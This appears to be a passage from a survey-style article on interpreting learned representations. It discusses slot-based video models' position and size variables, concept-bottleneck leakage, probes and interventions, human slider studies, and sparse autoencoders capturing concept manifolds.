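| Measure | Ideal | Invariant Slot Attention | SlotAug | GeoCo-SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (dB) | high | 44.1 | 43.2 | 44.2 |
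| Slope for radius | 1 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Slope for area | 2 | −0.01 | 1.06 | 2.02 |
| Error after a 6-pixel move (pixels) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position variable to drawn centre (pixels) | 0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Position variable to true centre (pixels) | 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Variation in radius at one size value | 0% | 29% | 36% | 14% |

GeoCo-SAVi did well on control, but its consistency was imperfect. When Huang and colleagues gave every object the same position and size, the radii still varied by 14% of their average.

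Much of the improvement may come from the training rather than the new convolutions. With ordinary convolutions and the same losses, the slope was already 0.72. Huang and colleagues also tried a decoder that draws each object at a standard size and then pastes it into place, as AIR did in 2016. This decoder had a slope of 0.98 and slightly worse reconstruction (43.5 dB).

The appearance swaps helped position more than size. Without them, exchanging appearances moved the drawn object by about 1 pixel instead of 0.4. The variation in radius increased by only about a fifth and stayed far below that of Invariant Slot Attention.

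### The centre of the drawing and the centre of the object

Huang and colleagues also trained GeoCo-SAVi on MOVi-C, whose videos show more complex objects than Obj3D's, against natural backgrounds. They tested it on 250 videos. On a grid 2 units wide, the position variable was on average 0.028 from the centre of the object the decoder drew, but 0.24 from the true centre of the object's visible part. In an image 64 pixels wide, these distances are about 0.9 and 7.6 pixels.

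The variable therefore describes the model's drawing accurately, but the drawing often doesn't line up with the object. The drawn centre was 0.234 from the true centre. Making the variable match the drawing more closely would barely reduce the error, because most of it arises when the model divides the scene into slots, for example when a slot covers only half a car.

Other results suggest that the slots are the problem. The regions assigned to objects overlapped the true ones by only 0.25 on average, where 1 is perfect. STAITUS, another recent video model with explicit position and size, did worse on all of these measures. Its position variable was 0.087 from the drawn centre and 0.34 from the true one.

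The match test thus needs to specify what the value should match. On MOVi-C, GeoCo-SAVi's variables are fairly reliable for editing a video, since a request for 1.5 times the size enlarges the radius by about 43%, but they are much less reliable for measuring where the objects are. Size was also less consistent on MOVi-C than on Obj3D, with radii varying by 32% at the same size value.

These comparisons come from one team, Huang and colleagues, who trained the competing models as well as their own. They matched the networks' capacity and amount of training but changed some of the designs. Their version of Invariant Slot Attention has a single size per object instead of separate horizontal and vertical sizes, and their version of SlotAug processes commands differently from the original.

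The confidence intervals that Huang and colleagues report reflect the choice of test videos, not differences between training runs, which were large for Invariant Slot Attention in tests by Biza and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also tested that model only on Obj3D. An independent replication is needed to check whether a slope of 0.094 is typical of the original design. Huang and colleagues link to their code, which should make this easier.

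### Named concepts that carry extra information

A variable can match its property and still carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers have studied this problem, called leakage, mostly in concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts from an image, then bases its final answer only on those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives an example in which the concepts include bone spurs and the answer is the severity of arthritis. A doctor could check the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

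In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) chose two concepts for handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the images. The correct value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, so the correct values couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a network that received only the two predicted values correctly classified 69% of the digits as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing.

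The exact probabilities carried the extra information. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than one that doesn't, even if both values round to "no". This information leaked even though the concept network had never been trained to tell odd from even.

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the model had variables for only two. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999 because its two named variables also carried information about the third.

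Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed that ordinary accuracy reveals little about whether a model uses its concept variables as labelled. They trained two models on 3D Shapes that differed in how strongly training rewarded correct concepts. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the final answer. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should not lower accuracy. One model kept its perfect accuracy, but the other's fell by 0.674, to about a third, because it had relied on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

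They measure leakage as the extra information that a predicted concept ĉ carries about the answer y, compared with the true concept c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information and H(y) is the information needed to specify the answer. A second score measures the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first score and the loss of accuracy after replacing the concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

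Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking whether the true concepts are enough to predict the answer. If they aren't, and no more labels are available, the task is in their view unsuitable for this kind of model. Otherwise, they recommend rewarding correct concepts strongly enough during training and making the final network flexible enough to combine them. Yes-or-no concepts should also be encoded in a correspondingly simple way. In the strictest version, the final network learns from the true concepts and receives only rounded predictions of them, which prevents leakage by construction.

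Each remedy has limits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts together could capture a surprising amount about the images. They also added a spare variable for the missing concept, but it didn't reliably learn that concept, and the named variables still leaked information. They propose penalising mutual information between the variables when the concepts are thought to be independent, and asking experts to refine the list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models let the final network use other information from the image, and that removing this access can make their answers much less accurate.

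Position and size variables could leak too. A position variable that is half a pixel further right for squares than for discs would pass all three tests to within a pixel, but a later network could use the difference to identify the shape. Mutual information could detect this, but only if someone measured it between the position variable and shape.

### A correct value and the computation behind it

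Passing the tests doesn't show that a network uses a variable for anything else. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a model called ECBM scored lowest, at 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values could all be correct and still not explain its answer.

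We also can't tell from a correct value how the network obtained it. In GeoCo-SAVi, the last step is easy to follow, because position is an average of coordinates weighted by attention. But the attention depends on features from an encoder with many layers, and we can't tell from a position of column 20 which features led the slot there. Huang and colleagues also allow the appearance vector to remain correlated with position and size, so that vector may hold the same information.

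In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Yi and colleagues' question-answering system had a similar problem, since its shape variable could be correct even when the network had relied on colour.

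## What can be read from a learned code after training

Researchers usually find out what the variables in a learned code represent in one of three ways, each of which shows something different. They change a variable and look at the redrawn image, train a probe to predict a property from the code, or change the code and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

### Traversals, probes and interventions

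A latent traversal changes one variable in small steps, holds the others fixed and redraws the image each time. If our square slides to the right as number 7 rises, the decoder uses number 7 for horizontal position, at least for that starting image. With another starting image, the effect may not be visible. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested people on curves that combined a straight line with a wave. When the wave was nearly flat, participants found it hard to see any effect of changing its frequency. Traversals also need a decoder, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't have.

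A probe needs no decoder, but it does need labels. It can show that a code contains a property without showing that the network uses it. Suppose a network decides whether our square is in the right half of the image. Its code has two numbers, a for horizontal position and b for side length, and its last layer computes

score = 3a + 0b

A linear probe can read the side length from b perfectly even though the last layer multiplies b by zero, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. A simple probe can also fail when the code does hold the property, if the property is in a form that the probe can't read.

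Researchers can test directly whether a decision uses a property by intervening on the code, which means changing the numbers that encode the property and checking whether the output changes. Changing b from 12 to 20 leaves the score the same, while raising a by 1 adds 3, so this decision depends on position (a) and not on size (b). If a property is spread over many numbers, researchers can change it by adding a vector to the whole code. For example, Gandhi and colleagues add a "red to blue" vector to an object's slot.

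Interventions can mislead too. If a network stores size twice and uses whichever copy is larger, lowering one copy may change nothing. A large change can also push the code to values that no real image produces, where the network may behave in ways it otherwise never would. Even a clear effect doesn't prove that "size" is the right name for a direction, since moving the code along it might also change brightness.

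### Whether people understand the variables

Ross and colleagues used the traversal to test how well people understand a learned code. Participants saw two images that a model had generated from different codes, with a slider for each latent variable of the first image. They had to move the sliders until the two images matched. On dSprites, the images had to agree by at least 90%, and participants could give up after 30 seconds.

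The researchers compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder that received the true factors, each with five latent variables. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried to solve five problems with each model. The table shows the share of problems they solved.

| Model | DCI disentanglement score on dSprites | Solved, dSprites | Solved, line-and-wave curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 83% |
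| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 34% |

The gap between the true factors and the plain autoencoder was much too large to be chance, but the VAE's position between them was less certain. Participants failed a quarter of the dSprites problems even with the true factors, so the score probably also reflects the time limit and how precisely people can set a slider.

Ross and colleagues also asked three students to think aloud while they worked. One figured out the true-factor sliders for dSprites almost at once. With the VAE, the same student found two sliders that moved the object diagonally, much like the code (x + y, x − y). The student could describe what these sliders did but found them confusing and had to experiment more.

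Papers usually present traversals as rows of still images, so the researchers tested those as well. Participants judged whether one hidden variable was low, medium or high in an image, using either traversals or groups of example images. Neither version of the task reliably distinguished the models. With example images of the line-and-wave curves, participants were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could match pictures without working out what the variable meant, and for angles the lowest and highest values looked almost identical. A convincing row of traversals in a paper is therefore weak evidence that readers understand the variable.

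Handwritten digits have no list of true factors, so the researchers could compare only learned models. They assigned 105 people to seven models, 15 to each. Among the models with five continuous variables, participants solved 38% of the problems for a plain autoencoder, 40% for a VAE, 51% for InfoGAN and 62% for a β-TCVAE. Individual scores varied by about 25 percentage points or more, so the order of these four models is uncertain.

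The best result, 73%, came from a β-TCVAE trained with labels to keep the digit's identity in a separate variable. All ten students interviewed commented on being able to choose the digit. The code that people understood best was thus partly symbolic, since only one of its variables had a meaning before training.

Longer codes were harder to understand. When the number of continuous variables rose from five to ten, students' average rating of how well they understood the partly labelled model fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to understand a code with 100 variables unless only a few matter at a time.

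### Several objects in a shared code

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, tested whether a network can keep objects apart without slots. They trained networks on five sets of simulated scenes, from coloured blocks on a grid to colliding 3D objects, and compared three kinds of training:

- Two contrastive models learned to predict the next frame's code and to keep that prediction away from the codes of other frames. One had a single vector for the scene and the other had slots.
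- A static contrastive model with a single vector learned to give a frame and an altered copy of it similar codes. It didn't predict anything.
- Two autoencoders with a single vector learned to redraw either the current frame or the next one. The researchers compared their images with those of Slot Attention.

Saanum and colleagues adapted the 2017 β-VAE score to measure how separable the objects were. They used pairs of frames in which only one object had changed, and a linear classifier had to identify that object.

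With more training data, the single-vector model that predicted the next frame separated objects better. The classifier's accuracy approached 100% on the two simplest datasets and reached about 70% on the other three, well above chance. Untrained networks scored slightly above chance, so training produced most of the separation. The static contrastive model also stayed near chance, which suggests that the separation came from learning to predict the next frame. Among the autoencoders, the one that predicted the next frame also generally separated objects better.

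A linear classifier can identify which object moved with high accuracy even when the objects share numbers in the code. Suppose moving the red cube changes two numbers by 1 and 5, while moving the blue cube changes them by 5 and 1. Both cubes affect both numbers, but the classifier can easily tell which one moved. Saanum and colleagues found overlap of this kind in their trained networks.

Saanum and colleagues suggest that the overlap in a shared code lets a network apply what it has learned about one object to another. In the single-vector model, the same action tended to change the code in similar ways for different objects, such as when the red cube or the blue cube was pushed along the same axis. In the slotted model, changes in the code were much more alike when they involved the same object than when they involved the same action.

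Part of this difference comes from the similarity measure. If the red cube is in slot 1 and the blue cube is in slot 2, pushing each one changes a different set of numbers, so the two changes have a similarity of zero, even if both slots encode movement in the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that a slotted network can't transfer knowledge between objects.

The single-vector model matched or beat its slotted counterpart at predicting the next ten steps in the simpler scenes and the next three in the harder ones, so slots weren't necessary for good predictions in these simulations. Saanum and colleagues didn't remove the information that the classifier had found and test the model again, so it's unclear whether the predictions depended on that information. They also leave open whether the results extend to natural video.

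### Causal effects inside a VAE

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, used interventions to trace how information passes through a VAE. They define a circuit as a set of latent variables, together with the encoder pathways leading to them, that carries information about one group of input features. They trained five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with three random seeds for each combination, for 75 runs.

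One of their measures, causal effect strength, is the average change in the decoder's output when one latent variable moves through a range of values. An earlier version moved every variable from −3 to 3. If a variable has a standard deviation of only 0.1, that range extends 30 standard deviations in each direction, far beyond the values used to train the decoder. The new version scales the range to each variable's usual spread.

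For β-VAEs, causal effect strength averaged 0.133 on images and 0.043 on tables. Circuits in the tabular models were also about half as modular. Causal effect strength had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error, so models that reconstructed their inputs poorly tended to have latent variables with weak effects. Roy and colleagues conclude that the poor reconstruction caused the weak effects, but the correlation can't establish this because a strong penalty on information could cause both.

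They also measured specificity, or how selectively a circuit responds to its own group of features. Specificity correlated with performance on later tasks at 0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in that performance.

The method for finding each layer's contribution has another problem. It replaces a layer's activations for one input with those for another, measures how far the code moves, and subtracts the effect of making the same replacement one layer later. In an encoder without skip connections, replacing a whole layer's activations makes all later activations match those for the second input. The code then moves the same distance wherever the replacement happens, so the subtraction credits the entire effect to a single layer.

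The study used only one image dataset, so its evidence about images in general is weaker than its evidence that findings about image VAEs may not apply to tables. Causal effect strength also measures how much a variable matters but not what it represents, so Roy and colleagues had to divide the input features into meaningful groups beforehand to connect variables with properties.

### Whole factors or single values

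The codes of large vision models contain far more numbers than anyone could examine with sliders, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on those codes. It rebuilds each code as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands, each multiplied by a positive number. Ideally, each direction, or feature, represents one concept, such as a rabbit's ears.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) suits concepts that are either present or absent better than factors with many values. Suppose a network stores our square's angle as the cosine and sine of four times the angle, so the code traces a circle as the square rotates. An SAE could rebuild that circle from three directions spaced evenly around it, or from 18 features that each cover 5 degrees of rotation. In the second case, one feature would respond only to squares between 30 and 35 degrees, and a researcher who examined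 only that feature would not see that the network encodes the full range of angles.

Changing a single feature would also be a poor way to turn the square. At 30 degrees, the code is (−0.50, 0.87). Doubling it gives (−1.00, 1.73), which is outside the circle and doesn't correspond to any angle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem in the language model Llama 3.1-8B. They found that the codes for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours each form a manifold, a curved shape such as a circle. When they moved the code from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

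All five types of SAE trained on the model needed many more features to represent these shapes than the number of dimensions each shape occupied. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. All the information about the year was present, but it was scattered over features that partly overlapped.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports similar fragments in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. An SAE covers more orientations than the individual neurons but still uses a separate feature for each narrow range.

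Fel and colleagues instead grouped directions into blocks, which their method switches on or off as a whole. In a two-number block, the vector's length can show how strongly a curve is present, and its direction can show the curve's orientation. In InceptionV1, a single block covered every orientation. About 59% of the block's variation followed a pattern that repeats after a full turn, 18% after half a turn, and 12% after a third of a turn. The half-turn pattern is like the code for an ellipse's angle, which uses twice the angle.

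Blocks can also make a code shorter to describe. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block contains three directions, identifying the same 30 directions individually among 3,000 takes about 239 bits. Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions for DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, even after they counted the other bits the descriptions needed. Blocks of two to four numbers worked best. When they allowed up to 16 numbers per block, the average block used only about three dimensions.

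In a test on artificial data with known shapes, the three versions of the block method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The test favoured the block method because the data were sums of a few such shapes, which is exactly what the method assumes. The two papers come largely from the same group at the company Goodfire, so their results aren't independent.

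Even when a block contains a whole factor, the numbers inside it aren't readable variables. Rotating them leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the same ambiguity that affects position and size in a VAE. Fel and colleagues choose as axes the directions in which the block varies most, but these needn't match properties that people would name. In SDXL, an image generator, they changed the appearance of hats, men and cups of coffee by moving through a block. Similar images appeared close together in the resulting grid, but its axes had no clear meaning.

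Blocks may also be a poor fit for some object properties. Gandhi and colleagues object that the method assumes each property is present only occasionally, whereas every object has a colour, a shape and a position.

DINOv3 provides indirect evidence about position, because an object's location is inferred from which image patches activate a block, not read from a variable that holds its coordinates. The model computes a vector for each patch, so a map of the patches where a block is active shows where the block's concept appears. With blocks of four directions, these maps were about five times smoother than with an ordinary SAE.

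The same layout could help keep properties with their objects, because a red cube and a blue ball in different places occupy different patches. But Fel and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses patches this way. Their experiments also don't show how a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, keeps "red" attached to the cube when it combines information from many patches.

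### Factors that nobody listed

The main argument for learned codes is that they can contain factors no designer thought to include. For example, Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE features from their language model that tended to be active together or to exclude each other, without specifying which concepts to look for. One group tracked the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

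In their clearest visual example, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects under a simulated sun and moved the sun around them. They then looked for blocks in DINOv3 whose activity changed with the lighting, and found one for brightness and another for shadows. Both responded to all twelve objects. DINOv3 had not been trained specifically to represent lighting, but the researchers had to choose lighting as the property to look for before they could find these blocks.

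A person must still name the variables found in a learned code. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats this as transferring a name from a property the person knows to a variable in the machine. The person changes the property and watches the variable. This is easiest if the variable responds only to that property and consistently rises or falls with it. A variable that stores a square's horizontal position under a scrambled numbering of the columns meets the first condition but not the second. It jumps up and down as the square moves steadily to the right, so few people would recognise it as position.

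People can also disagree about what a variable does. In Ross and colleagues' interviews, students described one variable of the β-TCVAE as "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". "Thickness" and "closedness" describe properties of the digit, while "0-1" and "2-0" describe only how one digit turns into another. One student felt they could understand some variables but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

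This objection limits the argument for learned codes but does not defeat it, because recognising a factor is easier than thinking of it in advance. A person who would never have listed measurement uncertainty as a factor can still recognise it from examples. However, larger codes take more work to examine. One of Fel and colleagues' comparisons used 32,768 directions, and grouping them into blocks of four would still leave 8,192 blocks to inspect.

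A factor named after training needs much the same tests as a variable that a designer named beforehand. Fel and colleagues could compare their brightness block with the true brightness because they controlled the sun in their rendered images. Scientific texts have no comparable true value for uncertainty, so the name that Bhalla and colleagues gave their group of features is much harder to check.
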